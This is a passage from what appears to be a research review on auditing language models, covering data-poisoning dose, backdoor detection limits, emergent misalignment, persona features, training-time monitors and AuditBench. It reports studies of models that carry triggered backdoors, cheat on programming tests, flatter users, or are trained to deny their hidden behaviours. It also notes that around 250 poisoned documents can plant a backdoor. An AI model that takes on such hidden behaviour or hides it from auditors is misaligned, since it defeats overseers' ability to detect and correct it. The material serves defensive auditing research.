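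Their test measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. It first adjusts the assumed temperature to fit the whole batch of replies, which accounts for much of the legitimate variation, and then counts the replies that remain highly surprising. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. When the team left the repetition penalty and similar penalties out of the calibration, the rate on the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%.

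The dose in this study is the share of replies that come from the substitute. With 200 short replies, the test detected a smaller relative of Google's Gemma 4 31B in 29% of audits at a dose of 5%, in 89% at 10%, and in nearly all at 25%. The 95% detection limit therefore lies between 10% and 25%. For the previous release of a Qwen model, the detection rate was 73% at the highest dose, so the limit is above 25%. Doubling the number of replies raised that rate to 96%.

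Other tests lose far more sensitivity when they are calibrated to tolerate routine variation. Under the same calibration, an adapted version of model equality testing detected none of the cases at a dose of 10%.

Another remedy is to test the behaviour that matters. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score the answers of both models for a chosen trait, such as toxicity, and ask whether the two sets of scores differ by more than a tolerance ε. Their method works like a series of bets against the claim that the difference is within ε. The auditor starts with one unit of money, and after each pair of answers multiplies it by

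(1 + φ(reference score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

where φ is a function that a small neural network learns from earlier answers. If the claim is true, the bets cannot make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

The team fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. With a larger tolerance, the test doesn't flag small shifts, but it is also less likely to detect real ones. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors.

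The more sensitive tests are useful instead for checking whether a model has changed since its audit. Suppose a regulator has thoroughly examined and approved a model, and can afterwards reach it only through the provider's interface. A cheap test every hour can show whether the provider is still serving a model indistinguishable from the approved one. The evidence from the original audit still applies until the test detects a difference, at which point the auditor knows to repeat the audit. For this purpose, even a harmless change is worth detecting, because the changed model is not the one the audit examined.

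The regulator has to compare every later model with answers recorded at the time of the audit. If the test finds no difference, any change is probably below its detection limit, which has to be known for that kind of change. An inspector with access to the weight files can detect a change to even one weight by comparing the files' checksums (short codes calculated from their contents).

Auditors often lack a trusted reference. *AgentProv* (2026), which compares how models choose software tools, cannot be used on a closed model without a trusted copy. According to *KBF* (2026), tests that compare an endpoint with its own past work poorly for resellers because a stable history is hard to collect. A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the old model, so an auditor would need to vary the prompts and mix them with ordinary traffic. If the poison entered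 the training data before the reference was made, both models contain it and comparing them will not reveal it.

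## How behaviour and internal signals respond to the amount of harmful data

TinyChange varied the amount of ordinary training data. To learn how much harmful data an audit can detect, researchers have to vary the amount of harmful data and measure the model's response. Several groups have done this since 2025. It is not obvious how to define the dose in their experiments, whereas eruption studies can measure it in teragrams.

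### Number or share?

Studies of data poisoning have often stated the dose as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If the effect depends on that share, poisoning becomes harder as training sets grow, because an attacker has to supply more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each normally trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team used three seeds per setting and also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual text, for a total of 72 models.

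The team measured the effect as the rise in perplexity (how unpredictable a text is, token by token) when the trigger was present. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The team tested nothing in between, so the smallest effective dose is somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

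Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If a developer found that 250 documents were enough on the small model and reported the result as "0.0035%", applying that percentage to the 13-billion-weight model would give about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times the number that works. A detection limit stated as a percentage could mislead in the same way. An audit that finds poisoning only above 0.0035% might seem excellent but miss every effective attack of a few hundred documents on a large model.

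The figure of 250 comes from tests that used the trigger, which an auditor would not normally know, so it is not a detection limit.

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and five runs per setting. A formula fitted to the results gives

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^m)

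where n is the size of the training set and m is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The share needed falls from 3% to 0.034%, while the number hardly changes. The team warns that other formulas would fit about as well. In a similar experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the backdoor switched the model's language to German, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three sizes of training set.

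The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest setting. When all the poisoned data came first, enough clean training afterwards almost completely removed the Llama backdoor.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

The near-constant number does not hold in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures a different outcome, how much poisoned text worsens a model's predictions on clean text, and finds that sensitivity depends on model size and how far training has progressed.

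Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report a more surprising exception in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned a particular name. These examples had no effect on their own. When 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task were added, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts with the name and none without it. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still had no effect, so longer training does not explain the difference.

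Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model has no reason to connect the German answers with the name. Clean examples show the task without the name. In a simplified statistical model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples. Unrelated clean data leaves the strength at 3%.

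A problem for dose series is that, when the total number of examples is fixed, increasing the share of harmful data can weaken its effect. In training sets of 30,000 examples, German answers rose to 59% of responses when 30% of the data was poisoned, then fell to zero when all of it was. A standard detection curve, in which more poison is always easier to find, would fit these data badly. The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour. After training on 970 examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction that invited the cheating, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples replaced four fifths of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%.

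A minimum number of poisoned examples was still needed. With 100,000 clean examples, the German backdoor appeared only when there were at least about 500 poisoned ones. The two studies may also be easier to reconcile than they seem, because Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets always included related clean examples in proportion to the poisoned ones.

A useful statement of dose gives the number of harmful examples, the number and kind of clean ones, and the training settings, including training length. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learn the task they are fine-tuned on before they become broadly misaligned, and stopping early avoided the misalignment entirely in 71% of cases.

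### The mixture experiment

Harmful data can also change a model's behaviour without any trigger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how much of a training set has to be bad before emergent misalignment appears. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect ones. One series mixed secure and insecure code, and the other mixed correct health advice with subtly wrong advice.

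To measure broad misalignment, the team asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for malicious intent, and the misalignment score was the share of answers graded 4 or 5. The team resampled incoherent and absurd answers so they would not count as malicious.

Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code data or 25% of the health advice data was incorrect. But a "toxic persona" feature inside the model had already risen substantially at 5% in both series, when the misalignment score was still zero.

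| Measurement | Insecure code | Wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature rises | 5% (300 examples) | 5% (300 examples) |
| Broad misalignment appears | 75% (4,500 examples) | 25% (1,500 examples) |

Every set had 6,000 examples, so the number and share of harmful examples rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Wang and colleagues caution that 25% is not a lower bound, since other poisoning studies have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

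### What the feature is and how the team found it

A model's activations have no obvious meaning by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to express them as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and people can often work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues' dictionary for the middle layer of GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, with 64 active at a time.

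They searched it in four steps:

1. Run the original model and nine misaligned versions on the 44 questions, and rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
2. Take the top 1,000 and add each one artificially to the original model's activations, to see which made its answers malicious.
3. Subtract the strongest candidates from the misaligned models, to see which made their answers normal again.
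4. Read the texts that most activate the features that remain.

Ten features remained. The strongest, tenth in the original ranking, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding it to the unmodified GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic villain. The team suggests that the model learned such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice activates one of them.

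The toxic persona feature is an intermediate step between the data and the behaviour, much as sunlight is between sulphur dioxide and surface temperature in the Pinatubo simulations. Measuring it can also reveal harm that the main test misses. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests scored zero for broad misalignment, but the feature was more active, and other tests found the model more deceptive.

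### Does a rise at 5% count as a detection?

Wang and colleagues suggest that such features could provide an early warning. A rise in one set of models is a good reason to investigate this, but setting a detection limit requires three more pieces of evidence.

The first is variation between training runs. The team used three seeds for its main comparison of correct and incorrect data, but doesn't report how many it used for the mixtures. If it trained only one model per mixture, the rise at 5% would include any effects peculiar to that run. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, because it appeared in both series and the feature generally increased with the share of bad data. But the probability that another model with 300 bad examples would show the same rise is unknown.

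An auditor also needs to know how much the feature changes after harmless fine-tuning. The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. The feature perfectly separated the aligned and misaligned models in the main comparison, and it stayed low after fine-tuning on several human-written datasets. But if an auditor sets the threshold at the highest reading among n clean models, the next clean model has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it. With nine clean models, one for each subject in the study, the false-positive rate is 10%, and lowering it to 5% would take 19 clean models.

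Finally, the team picked this feature out of 2.1 million because it rose in misaligned models, including one trained on insecure code, then found that it also rose in models trained on mixtures containing insecure code. An auditor looking for an unknown kind of harm would not know which feature to watch. The team partly addressed this by repeating the ranking with only the fine-tuning data and no misalignment test. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, high enough for a person reading down the list to find it.

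The behavioural score is also uncertain. If each of the 44 questions had received one answer, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of bad answers of up to 6.6%. With 25 independent answers to each, the bound would be about 0.3%. Part of the gap between 5% and 75% may come from the measurements themselves, because an average activation can register a slight shift, whereas the score stays at zero until an answer is bad enough to be rated 4.

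*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) provides the kind of threshold that the mixture experiment lacks, but for answers to multiple-choice questions rather than internal features. It fine-tunes each model on several harmless datasets and records the average and spread of the resulting change. A new model counts as shifted only if its change exceeds the harmless average by a multiple of the spread, set so that at most 5% of held-out harmless runs are flagged. This baseline matters because harmless training usually changes a model too. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on tasks that were not necessarily harmful raised its average misalignment scores for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud.

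### Later tests of persona features

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found evidence that persona features help to cause emergent misalignment. They studied four open models from three families, comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on correct answers in the same subject to cancel out changes due to the subject alone. In all four models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to rule-breaking characters, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in one aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned.

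The features that rose most did not have the strongest effect on behaviour, so an auditor can't infer from a large rise that the model has become more dangerous. The study also used one seed and full doses of harmful data, so it does not show whether the features rise early.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives stronger causal evidence from one 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf identified a small set of persona directions before any harmful training and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference.

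The same study shows that a sensitive signal can produce false alarms. Nadaf measured how far the first training step shifted the model's preference towards misaligned answers. Insecure code shifted it more than identical code presented as teaching material, a difference that did not appear in judged answers even after 375 steps. But a first step on ordinary chat data shifted the preference further than insecure code did, so a threshold low enough to flag the insecure code would also have flagged the chat data.

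Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. They find no general misalignment direction that transfers between misaligned models. Their result is compatible with Vetter and colleagues' if each model represents similar characters in its own way. Either way, an auditor could not assume that a feature found in one model would work in another.

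### Do internal signals give early warning?

The most direct test of early warning is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which measures the rates of both false alarms and missed detections. The study followed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters through fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, checking them every ten steps. The dose here is the amount of training on a dataset, not the share of the data that is harmful.

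At each check, the team measured how far the model's activations had moved along seven directions, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A statistical model fitted on other datasets used these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%. The team compared the alarms with the measured rate at 468 checkpoints from 36 runs, with three seeds for each combination of model and dataset.

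| Signal used for the prediction | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Single "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Size of the overall shift in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona direction detected nearly all the unsafe checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The autoencoder result is weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' method because the dictionary had only 256 features, compared with 2.1 million for GPT-4o.

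The best monitor gave little advance warning. It raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6% in four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. This is consistent with the mixture experiment, because Nghiem and colleagues built their monitor to predict when the behaviour would exceed 6%, and an alarm at 2% would have counted as an error. A monitor built to detect any harmful data might respond earlier, but it would also have to distinguish the effects of that data from those of harmless training.

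Those effects can be large. In a further experiment, the team fine-tuned some models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, training on the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones. The pattern across the seven traits still separated the two groups of models, with 0.9% of safe checkpoints flagged.

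Even these error rates hold only under familiar conditions. The monitor raised no alarms on the 12 runs in the main test that stayed safe, but with so few runs, the false-positive rate per run could still be as high as 22%. One version of the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint when the team applied it to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model without refitting. Refitting it on that model's own data reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

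### Traces that fade when the data is diluted

All these monitors look for a known kind of harm. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried to discover what a model had been fine-tuned on without knowing what to look for. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens.

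They then interpret this difference in two ways. They translate it into the words it most resembles, and they add an exaggerated version of it to the model's activations and read what the model writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and adding the exaggerated difference led the model to put recipes into a joke about a physicist. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an AI investigator given these clues identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for one that could only question the models.

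These models were trained on very uniform data. When every example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by always making baking-related text more likely, even when the text is unrelated. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the trace. The models then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text.

If uniformity in the training data causes the trace, diluting the data should weaken the trace. The team kept the number of false-fact examples at 40,000 and added between 4,000 and 80,000 pieces of ordinary text, which lowered the false examples' share from 100% to as little as 33%.

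Adding just 4,000 ordinary texts clearly weakened the trace in all three models, each with 1 to 2 billion weights. In Llama, this addition removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen and Gemma, the trace faded gradually and learning of the false facts declined much less, although a few telltale words remained in Qwen even at the highest proportion of ordinary text. With equal amounts of false and ordinary text, the AI investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject in any of the three models.

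The trace depends strongly on the share of unusual data in the training set, whereas the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied depend mainly on the number of poisoned examples. An auditor who calibrated the trace method on undiluted training sets would greatly overestimate its power to detect the same 40,000 examples mixed with other data. Ordinary chat training data is very varied and left little or no trace.

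### One dose, several detection limits

In the mixture experiment's broader set of tests, insecure code became more common slightly before general malice did. Three hundred insecure examples might therefore be above the detection limit for an internal feature but below the limits for both insecure code and malicious conversation. This is uncertain because nobody has measured these limits with enough clean and poisoned models.

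The choice of questions can change the detection limit as much as the choice between internal and behavioural signals. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on a wider set of 48. At those rates, an auditor would need 14 independent answers from the first set, or 49 from the second, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Li and colleagues found that models gave more harmful answers to questions that the original model represented as closer to the training data. An auditor who correctly guesses the subject of the harmful data can therefore detect a smaller amount of it.

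*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and finds that models with the same overall misalignment rate can show each kind at quite different rates. Two such models would have the same detection limit on the overall score but different limits on a test for one of the eight behaviours.

Behavioural tests sometimes have a lower detection limit than internal signals. In the Qwen and Gemma models trained on the most diluted data, the internal trace had nearly disappeared, but much of the false knowledge remained. An auditor who happened to ask about baking could have found it with a few questions.

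## Audits of models with known implanted behaviour

*Localize-and-Detect* is the most direct test so far of how an audit's success depends on the amount of poison. The researchers trained 108 Llama models with 8 billion weights each and ran the same audit on each model. The auditor did not know in advance what the poison made a model do, or when.

### Poisoning a single task

The attack comes from *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning that affects one task and needs no trigger phrase. An attacker might add training examples that pair requests for a short verse with responses that mention Guatemala. The fine-tuned model then tends to put Guatemala into its verses and mostly behaves normally on other tasks. To explain what is wrong with the model, the auditor has to find both the task and the planted content.

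The 108 models cover every combination of four choices:

- The target task is writing a short verse, a turn in a dialogue, or a long narrative based on a list of facts.
- The planted content is an animal, a location, a name or a year.
- The content appears as the same word or name every time, as the same full sentence, or as varying members of a category, such as Central American countries.
- The dose is 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples, added to 1,000 benign ones.

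This gives 36 models at each dose, each with a different attack, whereas the fifteen Pinatubo runs at each eruption size differed only in their weather. The number and share of poisoned examples also rise together, which matters because Clarke and colleagues found that the amount of clean data can change the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples.

### How the audit works

The auditor can query the fine-tuned model and the model it was made from, but cannot see the weights or the training data. The auditor also has a list of 141 candidate tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each.

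Stage A looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most:

1. The original model continues each prompt by up to 64 tokens.
2. Both models read the same prompt and continuation, and the auditor records the probabilities they give for the next token at each position.
3. The auditor measures how far the two sets of probabilities, p and q, differ at that position:

difference = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

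4. The auditor averages these differences for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

This measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and increases as their probabilities differ more. It cannot identify poisoning by itself, because harmless fine-tuning also changes the probabilities.

Stage B therefore looks at what the fine-tuned model writes on those three tasks:

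1. The auditor samples three responses to each prompt from both models, or up to 90 responses per model for each task.
2. The auditor collects strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the original model's. Words that the model merely repeats from a prompt do not count as new.
3. The task's score is the share of the fine-tuned model's responses that contain the most common of these strings.
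4. If the score is at least 60%, the auditor flags the model as poisoned.

In one verse model, "Guatemala" appeared in 87% of the responses and in none of the original model's, so the auditor flagged it.

The researchers call an attack successful if the planted content appears in at least 60% of responses to the target task, and they set the decision threshold to match. Currie's method would require fitting the threshold to the scores of clean models. Because they do not do this, they cannot choose the false-positive rate in advance and instead use the clean models to measure it afterwards.

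### Detection at each dose

The researchers tested Stage B alone by telling the auditor the target task. They then tested the complete audit, in which the auditor has to find the task first.

| Poisoned examples | Target task among Stage A's top three | Flagged when the auditor knows the task | Correct task reported by the complete audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 11 of 36 |
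| 30 | 25 of 36 | 24 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| 50 | 30 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 23 of 36 |
| All doses | 73 of 108 | 64 of 108 | 56 of 108 |

Even when the auditor knows the task, the detection rate at the highest dose is only 69%. If the 36 attacks are a fair sample of attacks of this kind, the 95% confidence interval is 52% to 84%. The interval excludes a detection rate of 95%, so the audit has no 95% detection limit within the tested range.

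A logistic curve fitted to the three counts would put the limit at about 115 poisoned examples, well beyond the highest dose tested. The curve fits poorly at a dose of zero, where it predicts that the auditor would flag 38% of tests, because Stage B flagged none of 430 tests on predefined tasks in clean models. The true curve must therefore rise steeply between 0 and 10 examples and then flatten considerably. A study of this attack would need doses below 10 to locate the rise and doses well above 50 to find out whether detection has stopped improving.

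The difference between 24 and 25 detections is too small to show whether the curve is still rising. Sampling new responses from the same models changed the complete audit's counts at the three doses from 11, 22 and 23 to 12, 20 and 23, and then to 12, 20 and 21.

In the complete audit, the target task has to stand out from the tasks that harmless training changed. Its average difference rose from 0.229 at 10 examples to 0.275 at 50, while the highest score among the other tasks showed no consistent change. Stage A rarely ranked the target task first, even at 50 examples. Where it did not, the top task was always one of the same two harmless tasks, which also ranked near the top in clean models.

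### One curve for three different tasks

Detection rates differed widely between the target tasks, which the overall rate does not show. When the auditor knew the task, Stage B flagged 31 of 36 verse models, 28 of 36 dialogue models and only 5 of 36 long-narrative models. The combined curve describes none of these tasks well, as was also the case for the four engine disks in the Department of Defense handbook.

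The long narratives could explain nearly all of the apparent ceiling. If the auditor caught every verse and dialogue model at 50 examples, and the long-narrative models at their overall rate of 14%, the combined rate would be 71%, close to the observed 69%. In that case, the verse attack might have a 95% detection limit, while the long-narrative attack would have none near these doses. But with only 12 models for each task at each dose, even detecting all 12 would show only that the true rate is above 78%, with 95% confidence.

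The long-narrative attack was weak partly because the planted content was only a small part of each training response. The researchers shortened the poisoned responses for eight of these attacks, kept every mention of the planted content, and trained each version with three seeds. Detections rose from 8 to 19 of 24 models with the same number of poisoned examples. Shortening the responses also made the planted content denser, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of density.

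Detection also depends on the auditor's budget. Stage B flagged 11 of the 36 long-narrative models when responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long, compared with 5 when the limit was 512. The longer responses gave the models more room to mention the planted content, but took twice as much compute to generate.

### Detection depends on the effect of the poison

Detection is much more closely related to the strength of the poison's effect than to the number of poisoned examples. When the auditor knew the task, Stage B detected 49 of the 53 successful attacks and 15 of the 55 weaker ones. The detection rate for successful attacks was 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 98%, so the true rate could be above or below the 95% target.

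However, success and detection are partly the same measurement. Both depend on how often a string appears in the same 90 responses, and both use a threshold of 60%. A successful attack that plants a fixed word or sentence is therefore detected by definition, provided the planted content includes a word that the original model never uses on that task. This applies to 35 of the 53 successful attacks. Of the other 18, which the audit could have missed, it caught 14, or 78%.

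Those 18 cases show where the audit can fail. Three had "Birds" as the planted word on the verse task, where the original model also writes about birds, and the audit missed two of them. In one of those two, "Birds" appeared in 92% of responses, but the auditor had to disregard it. The most common remaining string was "hello", at 56%, just below the threshold.

The other 15 attacks used categories, which spread the effect over several words. The audit caught 13 of them, sometimes through a side effect. In one weaker category attack, no Central American country appeared in 60% of the verses, but "shiny" appeared in 74%. That word occurred in three of the ten poisoned training responses and in none of the benign ones. The auditor was right to flag the model, even though the attacker had not meant to plant "shiny".

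Training settings can matter more than the number of poisoned examples. The researchers used low-rank fine-tuning for most of the models, but they trained all the weights of some models at a low learning rate with 50 or 100 poisoned examples. None of these 18 attacks succeeded, with the planted content never appearing in more than 28% of responses, and the audit detected none of them. At twice the learning rate, 16 of 36 attacks succeeded, and the complete audit reported the correct task for 15 of these.

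In 17 of the 18 failed attacks, Stage A still ranked the target task higher in the poisoned model than in a clean model trained on the same instructions with the original responses. An auditor with such a clean model might have found evidence of the poison before it strongly affected behaviour.

### Clean fine-tuned models as the baseline

The zero-dose models in this study were fine-tuned without poison. A poor audit can look excellent if it isn't tested on them. When the researchers removed the rules that compare responses with the original model's, Stage B detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models, but it also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones because many strings are common for a task.

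Testing every candidate task causes a similar problem, because each extra task is another chance for a false alarm. With all 141 tasks, Stage B flagged 106 poisoned models but also 21 of the 30 clean ones. Stage A limited Stage B to three tasks, which reduced the number of clean models flagged to one. A stricter threshold for the 141 tests would also have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed some of the poisoned models.

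The audit flagged one of 30 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 15% at one-sided 95% confidence. The researchers designed some of Stage B's rules after looking at false alarms on their clean models, so these models are not an independent test. They later trained six more clean models for another experiment, and the audit flagged none of them.

The flagged model shows how harmless training can resemble poisoning. It often wrote "make sure" when summarising dialogues, a task in its training data, while the original model never did. The researchers also trained 48 clean models, each on a different task. In three rounds of sampling, the audit flagged one, two and then one of these models. One model, trained to describe tables of data, used the word "record" in nearly every response. An auditor who does not know what a model was trained to do cannot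 tell such a word from planted content.

False alarms can also inflate the detection rate. In a matching set of 108 poisoned Qwen models, the complete audit reported the correct task for 61 and a wrong one for 20. All but one of the wrong reports named the same dialogue-summarising task that the audit had falsely flagged in the clean Qwen model. The detection rate is 75% if every flag counts as a detection, but 56% if only correct reports count.

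The researchers tested whether access to the models' internal states would help. When they measured internal signals against the original model, the signals placed the target task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 for Stage A. When they measured against the average change in clean fine-tuned models instead, the signals did so for all 108. But in three pairs of models, the best of these signals ranked the task first both in the poisoned model and in a clean model trained on the same task, so it shows which task a model learned but not whether anyone poisoned it.

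The study also measured the variation between training runs, which TinyChange did not. For 18 attacks, the researchers trained a second model with a different seed. The score on the target task typically changed by 0.039 between training seeds, compared with 0.033 when they sampled new responses from one model. Any comparison of two trained models includes this sampling noise, so retraining probably added little variation. A dose series may therefore need few repeat training runs at each dose, although a poison with a less repetitive effect might vary more from run to run.

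### What the auditor has to know

These results depend on the target task being on the auditor's list. When the researchers removed that task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It flagged the other eight because their planted content had spread to another task on the list.

The auditor's prompts also used the same instructions as the poisoned training examples. With reworded instructions, the complete audit reported the correct task for 34 models instead of 55. Part of the drop occurred because the poison had less effect with the new wording, as the median share of responses containing the planted content fell from 59% to 47%.

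The benign training data matters too, even though the attacker does not control it. The researchers retrained 12 of the models with the same 30 poisoned examples but with harmless data from more tasks:

| Harmless training tasks | Successful attacks | Correct reports, three tasks tested | Correct reports, ten tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| 40 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
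| 100 | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The attacks remained about as successful, but the extra training tasks pushed the poisoned task out of Stage A's top three. Testing ten tasks fixed this for the models with 40 or 100 training tasks. For the models with 20, it included a harmless task that set off false alarms, one of them in a clean model. An auditor who does not know how many tasks a model was trained on cannot choose the best number to test in advance.

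An audit designed for a different attack may find nothing. The researchers also tried a published scanner that searches for phrases that trigger a planted behaviour. It detected two of four models that had such triggers, but none of 18 models with a poisoned task, because those models have no trigger phrase. The text it drew from each of the 18 still contained fragments of the planted content.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

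*AuditBench* shows how much the training method can affect an audit, though it does not vary the dose. It covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, making 56 models.

The researchers implanted the behaviour by training the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either only examples of denials to imitate, or these together with examples of confessions to avoid.

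An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, the models trained on documents and on denials alone. The rate was 22.2% for the hardest group, the models trained on demonstrations and on both denials and confessions. The document-trained models may be easier to audit because they were trained on descriptions of their own behaviour and can repeat them. But the amount of training data also differed, with 40,000 documents for one format and 3,000 conversations for the other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

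The best tool also depended on the training. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. With a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text, it succeeded 58.0% of the time overall and more than 80% of the time on the document-trained models. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who measured a detection limit only on document-trained models could badly overestimate how often the audit would succeed on other models.

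Some behaviours were also much easier to find than others. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. One behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, almost never came up in ordinary chat. When a tool had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. These users gave the agent the clue it needed in 29 of 32 investigations of models trained on denials alone.

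These success rates are not detection rates in the sense used for Currie's method. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and the researchers tested no clean models, so the false-positive rate is unknown. Identifying a behaviour is also harder than noticing that something is wrong. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a tool found internal features related to programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions and missed the cheating.

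Researchers also have to check that the planted behaviour is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller Qwen models released with *AuditBench*. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed, so an audit that finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find.

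Training can also add unplanned behaviour. *AuditBench* reports that some of its models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. An error in the training data caused this, almost exclusively in the models trained on both denials and confessions. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In a dose series, a fault like this could let an audit separate poisoned models from clean ones without detecting the poison.

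### Audits with access to the training data

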